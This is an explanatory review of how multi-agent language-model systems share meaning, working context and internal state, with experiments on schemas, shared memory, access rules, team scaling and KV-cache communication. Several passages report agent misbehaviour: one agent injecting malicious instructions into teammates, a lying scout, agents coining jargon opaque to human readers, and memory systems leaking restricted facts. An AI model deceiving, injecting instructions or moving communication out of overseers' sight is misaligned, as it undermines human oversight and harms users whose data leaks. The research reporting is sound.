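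The gaps were in this third layer, where Yuan and colleagues identify only A2A, Agora and a protocol called PXP as having relatively explicit mechanisms. MCP, for example, has no mechanism for establishing that the caller of a `book_flight` function and the server behind it agree on what a booking involves. Developers fill the gap with prompts and custom adapters.

The ratings are coarse, and they describe specifications, not how agents behave. A capable model asked for a flight to Springfield can reply "Illinois or Massachusetts?" over any protocol that carries text in both directions. Limited support for clarification in a specification therefore matters only if agents fail to ask such questions on their own.

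### A protocol layer for meaning

Fleming and colleagues propose making the asking compulsory. They all work at Cisco, and they include Pandey, who made the case for an "Internet of Cognition". They would add two layers above the web protocols that carry agents' messages today. The lower layer would standardise message types such as request, refuse and propose, much as FIPA-ACL did. The upper one, the semantic layer, would settle definitions before work starts, mainly through a versioned schema that both agents use. The paper calls this schema a "shared context", although it contains definitions rather than information about the task.

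Their example is a request to book a flight from Los Angeles to New York next Tuesday. The procedure has five steps:

1. Hello. One agent's software sends the identifiers of the schemas it supports, among them `urn:contexts:travel:v2.1`.
2. Select. The other agent's software picks one that it supports too.
3. Lock. The first side confirms the choice. From then on, software checks the content of every message against that schema, and the agents can reuse the arrangement later.
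4. Ground. The semantic layer fits the request to the schema, which requires an airport code for the origin, an airport code for the destination and a date. It enters LAX and 4 November 2025, but "New York" could mean several airports.
5. Query. Instead of guessing, it sends a structured question about the one field it could not fill:

```json
{"concept": "ambiguous_parameter",
 "parameter": "dest_code", "value": "New York"}
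```

The other side replies with a code, and the booking can go ahead. If the schema lacks a term, the agents negotiate a meaning and can add it for future use.

The example also has a weakness that Fleming and colleagues do not discuss. Elsewhere in the paper, they say a careless agent might misread "next Tuesday", since some people use it for the Tuesday of the following week. Yet in their example, the semantic layer converts the phrase to 4 November without asking which Tuesday is meant. Checking a request against a schema can reveal that a date is missing, but any well-formed date passes the check, even if it is wrong.

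### What the test found

Fleming and colleagues compared three procedures. In the first, a model guesses from the request alone. In the second, it may ask a question in ordinary language if it wants to. In the third, it follows the ground and query steps, with a schema that lists possible values. They used 2,002 general-knowledge questions, of which 1,172 had more than one reasonable reading, and 330 flight bookings, of which 57 left the choice of airline open. A program that knew the right interpretation answered whatever the model asked. The percentages are correct results:

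| Task and model | Guess | Free to ask | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| Ambiguous questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Clear questions, Claude Sonnet | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Clear questions, Gemma | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bookings with the airline open, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Bookings with the airline open, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |
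| Other bookings, Claude Sonnet | 23% | 33% | 66% |
| Other bookings, Gemma | 29% | 52% | 86% |

The number of model calls helps explain the first row. A guess takes one call, and asking for clarification adds another. When Claude Sonnet was free to ask, it averaged 1.10 calls per ambiguous question, so it asked in only about one case in ten. This is the study's best evidence that leaving clarification to the model's judgement is not enough. It also suggests that part of the gain from 35% to 44% had another source, perhaps the wording of the prompt. On clear questions, the same procedure beat guessing by four points, though the model hardly ever asked for clarification.

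On ambiguous questions, the protocol's eight-point lead over free clarification is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. On bookings that left the airline open, Claude Sonnet's five-point lead is a difference of only three requests (41 correct against 38), which is too small to support a conclusion. The gains on the other bookings were much larger, probably because those requests could still lack a city or a date and the protocol made the model check every field.

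Fleming and colleagues then removed the list of possible values and ran Claude Sonnet again, with a sample of 300 general-knowledge questions. Accuracy on the ambiguous ones fell from 51% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, but stayed at 72% on the open bookings. They conclude that a schema matters when only someone who knows the field could spot the ambiguity, whereas any competent reader can see that a request doesn't mention an airline.

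That explanation fits the bookings better than the questions. Without the list, the model made a second call on every question, ambiguous or clear, so it seems to have treated them all as unclear. It always asked and the replies were always correct, yet it did hardly better than guessing. The list may have helped mainly by showing the model which readings to choose between. If so, the result is hard to apply outside a test, where nobody has a list of the possible readings of an open question.

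Fleming and colleagues acknowledge most of the test's other limits. A real partner would sometimes misunderstand the query or not know the answer. They ran each condition once and did not check their automatic scoring against human judgement. They also claim that the protocol adds no overhead when a request is clear, but they counted model calls in a set-up where a lookup supplied the replies, so a real partner's work would be extra. The experiment covers only the ground and query steps. It did not test whether two companies' agents would find a common schema, which is the purpose of the first three steps. The results also don't show that a new network layer is needed. A developer could write the same field-by-field check into an agent's program and send the query as an A2A task that is waiting for input.

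### Definitions that agents write themselves

Agora, which Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets agents define the schema themselves. Two agents that have never dealt with each other start by communicating in ordinary language. If they expect to repeat an exchange, one of them writes a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages and how to interpret them. Once both accept it, they refer to it by a short identifier computed from its text, so any change to the wording produces a different identifier. Each agent can then have its model write ordinary code to handle those messages, and needs the model again only when something unusual happens. Other agents can adopt the same document. Yuan and colleagues give Agora full marks on all three semantic functions. According to them, when a message does not fit the protocol, the receiver returns a structured error with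 advice, and either the sender corrects the message or the two agents negotiate again.

The shared identifier proves that both agents have the same text, but they may still interpret it differently. A document with the wording "date of appointment, in figures" would cause the same problem the clinic had. But a person could at least find the ambiguous wording in the document and correct it for every later exchange.

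Outshift's own answer is Accord, a protocol it released as open-source software in November 2026. VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), an article sponsored by Outshift, presents Accord as a layer on top of A2A and MCP that lets agents agree on the intent of a task before they begin. A companion protocol, Concord, is for coordinating the work once it is under way. The article does not explain what messages agents exchange under Accord or how they establish that they agree, so Accord's advantage over a well-written prompt is so far only an assertion.

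The article's example shows the kind of misunderstanding such a protocol would have to detect. A sales agent reports that a customer needs a feature to support 100,000 users. The engineering agents build it for 100,000 users in total, but the customer meant 100,000 simultaneous users. Both sides would have accepted the number, and so would a schema with a "users" field. Only a field for "simultaneous users", or an agent that asked what the number meant, would have revealed the difference.

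### Fixed schemas or negotiated meaning

Checking a message against a fixed schema takes little compute, because ordinary software can do it without calling a model. The schema also gives outsiders a standard for deciding who was right. But it covers only the distinctions its designers thought of. It is also hard to keep everyone on the same vocabulary. KQML split into dialects, and agents from different projects could not understand each other even though they nominally used the same language.

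Agents that negotiate meaning can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but each round of questions requires more model calls, and in the experiments agents asked too rarely and accepted too readily. Negotiation can also produce a language that only the participants understand. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes an experiment called Emergence World, in which eight small populations of agents interacted over days and weeks. Agents in one population nicknamed outside reviewers "cold hands", and agents in another used "the ledger remembers" to mean that an agent's record could be held against it later. Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it, and they soon used the terms without explaining them. A newcomer, or a person reading the log, would have to work out the meaning from earlier conversations.

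For routine transactions, the evidence favours a fixed list of fields and a rule that the agent must resolve each one before it acts. Most of the benefit in the booking test came from that rule, and a shared list of possible values added nothing measurable to accuracy. Open-ended work needs negotiation, because no schema will contain every distinction that matters. In that work, agents can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by restating a request in different words before starting and by writing down any definition they agree on. Where a mistake would have serious consequences, as with a dose, a payment or a date, a fixed format is worth the loss of flexibility. If the clinic's schema had required dates in year-month-day order, neither agent would have needed to ask about the date.

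## Shared working context that people can read

Shared context is information about a task that several agents can read, and sometimes change, while they work. It can prevent two agents from having different dates for the same appointment, which can happen even when they agree on how to write a date. Most systems keep shared context as text, files or database records, so people can also open and correct it.

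### How it differs from a log, a memory or a summary

A log records events in the order they happened. A patient's log would list Tuesday's appointment, its cancellation and the new date, so a reader would have to work out which date is current. Shared context gives the current date. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace that keeps shared context strictly separate from logs. It saves task settings, generated files and their version history, but not conversations, reasoning or records of tool calls. A colleague who loads the workspace edits a separate draft, so unfinished changes don't affect the published version.

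An agent's memory may last for months, but it becomes shared context only when other agents can read it. If one agent hands another a summary, the recipient doesn't see later changes to the original and can't look up what the writer left out.

### From blackboards to language-model agents

The idea of a common workspace comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program of the 1970s that Lee Erman and colleagues described in 1980. Its specialised modules shared a data structure called a blackboard, which held competing guesses about an utterance, from syllables up to words and phrases. Each module was triggered by certain kinds of entry on the blackboard, so it didn't need a record of which other modules existed. For example, when a likely syllable appeared, a word module could add words that contained it, and a grammar module could use those words to predict the words next to them. When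 several modules were ready to run, a scheduler chose which went next.

David Gelernter's programming system Linda (1985) made the workspace more general. Programs put short records, called tuples, into a common pool and look them up by content. As Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note, the program that produces a record and the one that uses it never have to name each other. Three operations do most of the work:

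```
out("referral", "cardiology", "patient 17")   # add a record
rd("referral", "cardiology", ?patient)        # copy a matching record
in("referral", "cardiology", ?patient)        # take a matching record out
```

If nothing matches, `rd` and `in` wait until a matching record arrives. Only one program can take a given record out, so two agents can't both accept the same referral. Linda has no operation for overwriting, so a program that wants to change a record must take it out and put a new one back. No other program can change the record in the meantime.

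Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, built a blackboard for language-model agents that answer questions from a large, disorganised collection of files. It works in five steps:

1. A model sorts the files into groups by name. Each group gets a file agent, which studies its files in advance.
2. The main agent posts a request for the data it needs, without naming a recipient.
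3. Each file agent, and one agent that searches the web, decides whether it can help.
4. Those that can help reply. A file agent names the relevant files and explains how to load and process them.
5. The main agent uses or ignores the replies and writes a program that computes the answer.

On three benchmarks, this system solved 13% to 57% more problems than the best alternative. The alternatives included a coordinator that assigned the work directly, which needs information about what each helper can do. The score for finding the right files rose by at most 9%, so better searching probably explains only part of the gain. Salemi and colleagues had the helpers write their replies to a separate board that only the main agent can read, so that the helpers wouldn't influence each other. In Hearsay-II, by contrast, the modules were supposed to build on each other's partial results. The experiment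 is therefore stronger evidence for open requests for help than for a common workspace.

A language-model agent runs only when a program calls it, so an entry in a shared file has no effect until something makes an agent read it. In the patient's case, a new date in a shared file would have helped only if something had also restarted the pharmacy agent.

In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the program that runs a team of software-writing agents to pass findings between them. When an agent discovers something, such as that a function returns nothing if a user doesn't exist, it saves the finding with the function's name. When another agent opens that function, the program shows that agent the finding. Xue and colleagues estimate that in teams that only exchanged messages, repeated exploration accounted for 26.8% of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

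### How much of the context each agent gets

Designs differ mainly in who decides what is relevant:

| Design | What the reader gets | Who decides what is relevant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Everything so far | The reader | Costly when long, and exposes everything |
| Summary | A short account | The writer | The reader can't recover what is missing |
| Retrieval | Entries that match the current question | A search program | Misses entries that are relevant but worded differently |
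| Common files | Whatever the reader opens | The reader | The reader may not look, or may use an old copy |
| Blackboard | New entries of certain kinds | A rule about what to watch for | Somebody must foresee the kinds |

Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026) describes how one engineering team made this choice. A coordinator talked to the user and passed requests to specialist agents, which separate teams built and updated on their own schedules. An A2A message can carry an identifier for the conversation, but a specialist that receives "tell me more about option 4" also needs the conversation itself. The engineers considered three patterns:

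- In a shared store, the coordinator sends only the identifier, and the specialist reads the history from a database that both can use. Messages stay small and no detail disappears. But every specialist needs a connection and credentials, and may see more than it should.
- With embedded context, the coordinator puts the history and other relevant facts into each message. Specialists need no storage, and the coordinator controls what each one sees.
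- With a store per agent, each specialist keeps its own record of the conversation. These records can drift apart, and every team has to run a database.

They chose embedded context, with the coordinator summarising the history after every ten turns. They argue that this is the safest pattern to start with because a specialist can add its own store later without any change to the coordinator, whereas moving from a store to embedded context means redesigning the coordinator. They recommend a shared store for trusted internal services, or for conversations too long to summarise.

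These reasons are sensible, although the article supports them with one project and no measurements. Embedded context is a summary, so a coordinator without a pharmacist's expertise can leave out the drug history, as the symptom agent did. Letting the specialist request more context, which A2A allows, would reduce this risk.

### Two agents change the same entry

Suppose a clinic's agents share an entry about a patient. In version 7, the next visit is on 9 March and the patient's tablets will last until 30 March. The scheduling agent and the pharmacy agent both read this version. The scheduling agent moves the visit to 23 March, because the patient has tablets until the 30th. The pharmacy agent supplies a smaller pack that lasts until 16 March, because the doctor is due to see the patient on the 9th and may change the dose.

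The scheduling agent saves the whole entry with its new date. The pharmacy agent then saves its own copy, which has the new supply but still gives the visit as 9 March. The change of appointment disappears, and neither agent gets an error message. There are three common ways to prevent this:

| Method | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | The pharmacy agent can't open the entry until the scheduling agent has finished, and then reads the new date | Others wait while a slow agent works, and two agents may each hold a lock the other needs |
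| Version check | The pharmacy agent's change says it starts from version 7. The store is now at version 8, so it refuses the change and the agent reads the entry again | The agent repeats work |
| Merge | The store sees that the agents changed different fields and keeps both changes | Nobody looks at the combination |

In the merged entry, the visit is on 23 March but the tablets run out on 16 March, so the patient has none for a week. The merge preserved both edits, but each edit relied on a fact that the other had changed.

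The lock and the version check catch the problem only because both facts are in one entry. If the visit and the supply had separate entries, each agent would change an entry that nobody else had touched, and both changes would pass. Database researchers call this write skew. A database can prevent it by also checking, before it accepts a change, that nothing the writer read has changed since. This is harder with a language model, which may have hundreds of entries in its context. The store can't tell which of them affected the decision, and checking them all would block many harmless changes. The agent could instead state what it relied on:

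```json
{"entry": "supply", "based_on": 7,
 "set": {"tablets_until": "2027-03-16"},
 "relies_on": {"visit": "2027-03-09"}}
```

AECP applies this idea to code. Agents register the parts of each other's work that they depend on. If one of those parts changes, the program marks the dependent agents as out of date and doesn't let them finish until they have read the new version. They still have to work out what to change in their own code.

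Xue and colleagues tested five models on three sets of programming projects. Teams using AECP passed 52% of the tests on average, compared with about 41% for the same teams with free-form messages and 47% for a single agent. Teams that worked on separate copies, which a manager then merged, passed about 48%. AECP also shares findings and checks finished code against the agreed interfaces, so these figures don't show how much the rule about outdated work contributed.

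Agents can also avoid conflicts by staying out of each other's files. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents spent 12 hours building a game in a shared code repository. Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted, though their games, like all the others, were bad.

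According to *AIM* (2026), no existing benchmark tests whether a shared memory stays correct while several agents update it at once. Most of the evidence on this problem therefore comes from software projects, which, unlike a patient's file, have tests that reveal many inconsistencies.

### Who may read an entry

If every agent could read the whole file, the insurer's agent would see medical details it has no right to. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, propose a rule that decides access entry by entry. Each user has private memory, and there is also a shared tier. Every entry m carries permanent labels, including the agents that produced it, A(m), and the resources they used, R(m). The system also keeps a current list of the agents each user may call, A(u, t), and of the resources each agent may use, R(a, t). When agent a serves user u at time t, it may draw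 on these entries:

M(u, a, t) = { m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }

An agent can read an entry only if the user has permission to call every agent that contributed to it and the reading agent has permission to use every resource used to produce it. The system checks these permissions each time an agent reads, so withdrawing one also blocks access to old entries that depend on it.

Suppose the insurance agent learns from a claims database that the patient has better cover at another clinic, and saves that as an entry. A receptionist asks the scheduling agent for an appointment. If the scheduling agent isn't allowed to use the claims database, it can't see the entry, even though the name of a clinic reveals little about anybody's claims. Rezazadeh and colleagues allow for rules that redact an entry before saving it, but somebody must decide what is safe to release.

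The rule as written also misses some restrictions, because the labels list the resources an agent used but not the entries it read. An agent could read a restricted entry and save a conclusion based on it without opening the database, and the new entry would lack the restriction. The system could copy the labels of everything an agent has read onto everything it writes, but before long most entries would be off limits to most agents.

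*GateMem* (2026) tests how well language models keep to such rules. One assistant serves many people in a simulated hospital, office, school or household, so the benchmark covers access but not simultaneous editing. People add facts, change permissions and ask the assistant to forget things, and 2,218 test questions then check what it reveals. A violation is a leak or a failure to refuse or redact. With GPT-5.4, the results were:

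| Method | Useful answers, medical | Violations, medical | Useful answers, office | Violations, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 33.9% |
| Retrieval | 64.8% | 25.0% | 74.0% | 29.8% |
| Retrieval with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 76.0% | 19.9% |
| Mem0, a memory system | 38.1% | 28.1% | 40.3% | 16.4% |

In the medical cases, the assistant was by far the most useful when it had the full history, and it broke the rules no more often than with filtered retrieval. One reason is that a search can return a fact without the later message that restricts it. But the average medical case is only about 3,400 tokens long, while a real hospital's records would not fit into any model's context window. How well deletion worked depended heavily on the model. With the full history in the office cases, GPT-5.4 failed to treat deleted information as forgotten in 4.5%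 of tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed in 64.9%.

Many leaks came from indirect questions. In one case, a relative asked whether a chart was the dermatology one or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. A memory system labelled its answer as redacted but still revealed which chart it was. Instructions to the model are therefore weak protection for sensitive facts. Filtering entries before the model sees them, as Rezazadeh and colleagues do, is safer but makes the assistant less useful.

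### False entries

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that shared memory needs more than access control, because an entry that an agent is allowed to read may be wrong. The system also needs a way to decide which proposed entries become common memory, what evidence they need and how to record disagreement, with a person or an explicit procedure making the final decision. The paper offers this as a design hypothesis.

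Anthropic tested how well models detect false reports on their own. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two roads to take. It relied on four scripted scouts that each reported part of the truth. One lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

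Suppose one road allows 60 km/h and the other 55. Three scouts report the faster road's speed correctly, and the liar reports it as 20. A listener that trusts everyone averages the reports to 50 and takes the slower road. Anthropic compared the models with this strategy and with one that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

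A shared store can make lies harder to detect than they were in this experiment, where the listener always knew which scout had sent a report. If the store doesn't record authors, readers can't use contradictions to judge which agents are unreliable. Agents also copy from each other. If two of them read a false entry and repeat it in their own words, the next reader finds three entries that agree, and a rule that drops any source contradicted by two others would remove the honest one. Each entry should therefore include its original source, so that copies count only once. Even then, many facts have a single source, such as what a patient told one nurse, so there is no second report that could expose a mistake.

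AECP has a partial remedy for code. An agent can attach a short test to a finding, and the program runs the test before sharing the finding and again if another agent doubts it. Xue and colleagues also had one agent try to pass malicious instructions to its teammates. With free-form messages, the instructions reached other agents in 19 of 20 cases, and those agents acted on them in eight. With AECP, the instructions reached no other agents, but only because AECP has no message channel. The researchers did not test instructions hidden in the shared entries.

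### When splitting the context pays

One agent doing all the work in one context avoids all these difficulties. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommended this approach in a June 2025 article, "Don't Build Multi-Agents". It argued that every action involves unstated decisions. If one subagent draws the background for a copy of Flappy Bird and another makes the bird, their styles may not match, even if both know the whole task. Cognition suggested using a separate model to compress the single agent's history when it grew too long.

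The same week, Anthropic described a research system that did split the work. A lead agent planned a search and sent out subagents in parallel, each with its own context. Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Context Engineering 2.0* that the lead agent saved its plan outside its context when it handled more than 200,000 tokens, and used interim results to decide what to search for next. They think such teams work partly because a team can process more tokens than a single agent. Anthropic said the system used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

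The two companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Separate searches share far fewer decisions than the parts of a program do, and Anthropic advised against using teams of agents for tasks where every agent needs the same context. In August 2026, it similarly reported that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble working as long-lived peers.

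Anthropic's later search for security flaws shows how hard such comparisons are. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the group found were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. Within the same code, the group and the independent agents found about the same number of flaws per token. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, drawing on a proof by Ao and colleagues, warn that a gain can't be attributed to coordination if the team also had access to more information.

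Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, controlled for more of this. The current version of the study compares 260 configurations of models, tasks and team structures, with the same tools and the same total budget for single agents and teams. It covers four kinds of team: isolated agents, a coordinator with subagents, peers who debate, and a mixture of the last two. The table gives the change relative to a single agent:

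| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because they can study news, company filings and operations separately. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although the first two jobs were unnecessary, and used much of its budget on messages. Teams had the same budget as single agents, so each member could take fewer steps, and the results may understate what teams can do when money is not a constraint.

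Kim and colleagues also derive a rule that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is uncertain because they calculate it by dividing the estimated effect of the number of agents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, by another estimated effect. Some results also don't fit the rule. A team helped on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, while most teams did no better than a single agent on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34.4% of the time. Whether the work divides into independent parts is a better guide to whether extra agents will help.

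*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) examines whether a team of agents that all run the same model can do anything that one agent can't. Xu and colleagues had a single agent play each role in turn within one conversation. With GPT-4o mini, one workflow scored 73.5 on questions that require several facts, whether a team or a single agent carried it out. Another workflow's score fell from 72.1 to 68.4 with a single agent, but its estimated cost also fell, from $1.44 to $0.53, because the single agent didn't have to process the same text again for every role.

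They also prove that the two arrangements produce the same results if the tools are predictable, the randomness is the same and the next step depends only on the visible history. But the proof assumes that each team member sees the same history as the single agent would, so it covers only teams that already share everything, not agents with different permissions or owners.

Whether a single agent or a team works better also depends on the size of the project. With Claude Opus 4.6, Xue and colleagues found that a single agent was best on small programming projects and a team using AECP was best on large ones. With the stronger Opus 4.8, the difference between a single agent and a team was within the variation between runs on two of the three sets of projects. They then let Opus 4.8 map which parts of a project depended on each other and choose the number of agents. It gave 39 of 104 projects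 to a single agent, which finished them in 46% less time than a team of three and scored just as well.

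## Sharing a model's internal state instead of text

When one language-model agent writes to another, the first model compresses its computation into words, and the second has to compute its own internal state from them. Several systems skip the text and pass on the first model's internal state, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. This saves time and may preserve information that words leave out. But people can't read such an exchange, and tests from 2026 suggest that the receiving model often makes little use of what it receives.

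### Activations and the key-value cache

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it using the tokens that came before. These intermediate lists are the model's hidden activations, or hidden states. The model uses the last one to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

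Each layer draws on earlier tokens through keys and values, which are lists of numbers it computes for every token. For a new token, the layer also computes a query and compares it with all the earlier keys. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value the layer mixes into the new token's activation. Earlier keys and values don't change, so the program saves them in a key-value cache. A model reads faster than it writes because it can process all the input tokens in parallel but needs a separate pass for each new token.

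*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) timed an exchange in which one small model wrote an 80-token analysis of a question for another. The exchange took 1,596 milliseconds. The first model spent 1,312 milliseconds writing the analysis, and the second spent 32 reading it.

Text can also lose meaning. In an example from the same paper, a coding model sends a writing model an instruction to insert text at a formatting marker. The coding model treats the marker as a paragraph break, but its message doesn't convey this, and the writing model puts the text in the wrong place. A cache can hold information that the words it belongs to don't. Fu and colleagues had a model read worked examples and then a question, and deleted the examples' part of the cache before the model answered. It got 62.3% of questions right, compared with 58.4% when it never read the examples and 63.4% when their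 cache stayed in place, so the question's part of the cache contained something useful from the examples.

### How large a cache is

The size of a cache per token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value. Heads are parallel units within a layer that each have their own keys and values, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. With 32 layers, 8 heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. The cache for a 10,000-token text is then about 1.3 GB, while the text itself is about 40 KB.

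Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has these dimensions. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model takes 4 seconds to read 40,000 tokens on one data-centre processor, or 0.08 seconds if it can reuse an existing cache. But that cache is 5.2 GB, and sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second network link would take more than 4 seconds. The receiver could read the text itself in that time, so sending a cache makes sense mainly over the fast connections inside a data centre.

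### Four methods

DroidSpeak lets one model reuse another's cache when both are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. When the receiver copied the whole cache, most pairs of models lost over half their accuracy on a set of questions that require several facts. Liu and colleagues then copied one layer at a time and found that, on average, only about 11% of layers caused a large drop. These layers differ between pairs of models but stay much the same across inputs, so DroidSpeak identifies them in advance. The receiver recomputes only those layers while the cache for the others loads. Over eight pairs of models and six datasets of questions, summaries and code, the receiver started answering up to 3.1 times sooner than if it had processed the text itself, with a negligible loss of quality. DroidSpeak saves processing time but gives the receiver no information that it couldn't have got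 from the text.

Cache-to-Cache connects models that may differ in size and family. Both models read the same question, and a small trained network, the fuser, combines their caches. For layer n of the receiver, the new cache is

Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ)

where Cₙ is the receiver's own cache, Sₙ is the cache from the matching layer of the other model, and Fₙ is the fuser's correction. The fuser matches layers from the top down, last with last, and a gate switches the correction off in layers where it doesn't help. Only the fuser needs training. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2% higher than with either model alone and 3.1 to 5.4% higher than when one model wrote its analysis as text. Fusing was also about 2.5 times faster. In the timed example, it took 445 milliseconds, against 308 for the receiver working alone.

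In LatentMAS, the agents also do their reasoning without words. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, run four copies of one model as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. It doesn't pick a token. The program takes the planner's last hidden state and feeds it back in as the next input, after multiplying it by a fixed matrix that makes it resemble an ordinary input.
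3. The program repeats this up to 80 times. Zou and colleagues call the resulting states latent thoughts.
4. The critic receives the planner's whole cache, which covers both the question and the latent thoughts, and puts it in front of its own.
5. The critic and the refiner continue in the same way, and only the solver writes text.

The method needs no training. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the percentages of correct answers were:

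| Test | One agent | Team using text | Team using LatentMAS | Speed relative to text team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 3.2× |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 91.0 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 2.9× |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 53.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 2.1× |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 64.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 | 2.8× |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 39.9 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 6.8× |

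Across all nine benchmarks and several model sizes, LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate than the text team and four times as fast. The speed gain is large and consistent, but the accuracy gain is smaller and less consistent. On the medical questions, the text team achieved nearly all of the same improvement over a single agent.

In *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to identify the factors behind agents' hidden states. They assume that a set of unobserved factors, Z, produces the states of all the agents, H, through an unknown function, H = f(Z). In their example, two agents advise on how to get to an airport. One recommends a car because of the luggage, the other recommends a train because it is punctual, and both consider speed. Speed is a shared factor, and luggage and punctuality are private.

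To find such factors, Zheng and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the combined states and then reconstructs them. They penalise it for linking a factor to more states than necessary, so the links show which agents each factor affects. Each agent then receives the factors relevant to it as extra numbers in front of its next input. Zheng and colleagues prove that this kind of model can separate shared factors from private ones, provided that f loses no information, is smooth and varies enough across the data. The proof doesn't establish that a language model meets these conditions. The factors also come without labels, so a person still has to work out what each one means, such as "speed".

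### Whether the receiver uses the content

A receiver may score higher with a latent message without using what the sender worked out. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested for this by giving the receiver the cache from a different question. If the sender's reasoning matters, the wrong cache should lower accuracy.

The first test used made-up tasks that the receiver could not solve alone. The sender saw a list matching four invented names to four invented words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right LatentMAS cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from an irrelevant list, it got about 24%, close to chance. With a cache made for another question, it got only 11%, because it usually followed the wrong list. This shows that the cache can carry facts and that the receiver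 uses them. The receiver also scored 100% when it had the list as text, so the cache could not do better than text on this test.

The results were different on the standard benchmarks. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either the right cache or the wrong one. On the medical questions, using the wrong cache lowered the score by 0.4 points, while replacing the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7. Comparing the real cache only with zeros would therefore have attributed to the sender's reasoning an effect that almost any question's cache could produce. Cheng and colleagues interpreted the 2.8% benefit reported by Zou and colleagues as 2.8 percentage points, and could rule out a benefit that large from the right cache in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark.

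Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran a similar test and found that messages carried more content on harder problems. On competition mathematics, LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points. A message from a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, and the other 6.7 required the right message. Their samples were small, with at most 100 school mathematics problems per model, and some effects changed sign between the 4B and 8B models.

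Other methods were worse at passing on private facts. In the test with invented names, a released version of Cache-to-Cache did no better with the right cache than with a wrong one. This may be because both models always received the same input during training, so the fuser never had to convey a fact that only one of them had. The result therefore doesn't refute the benchmark gains, but we can't assume the fuser will pass on a patient's drug history.

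The strongest support for latent messages would be a latent team beating a text team on a task where each agent holds different evidence. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) reports one such comparison. Specialist agents that shared full caches answered 33.8% of questions exactly right, against 23.1% with text, and took an estimated 2.4 seconds instead of 3.0. They transferred an average of 279 MB per question. The test had only 65 questions, so the difference is seven answers. All these experiments also used models far smaller than today's best, which may lose less information when they write text.

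### Weights, matching representations and trust

Cache transfer requires control over the software that runs both models. A customer who uses a commercial model through a text-only service can't insert a cache into it.

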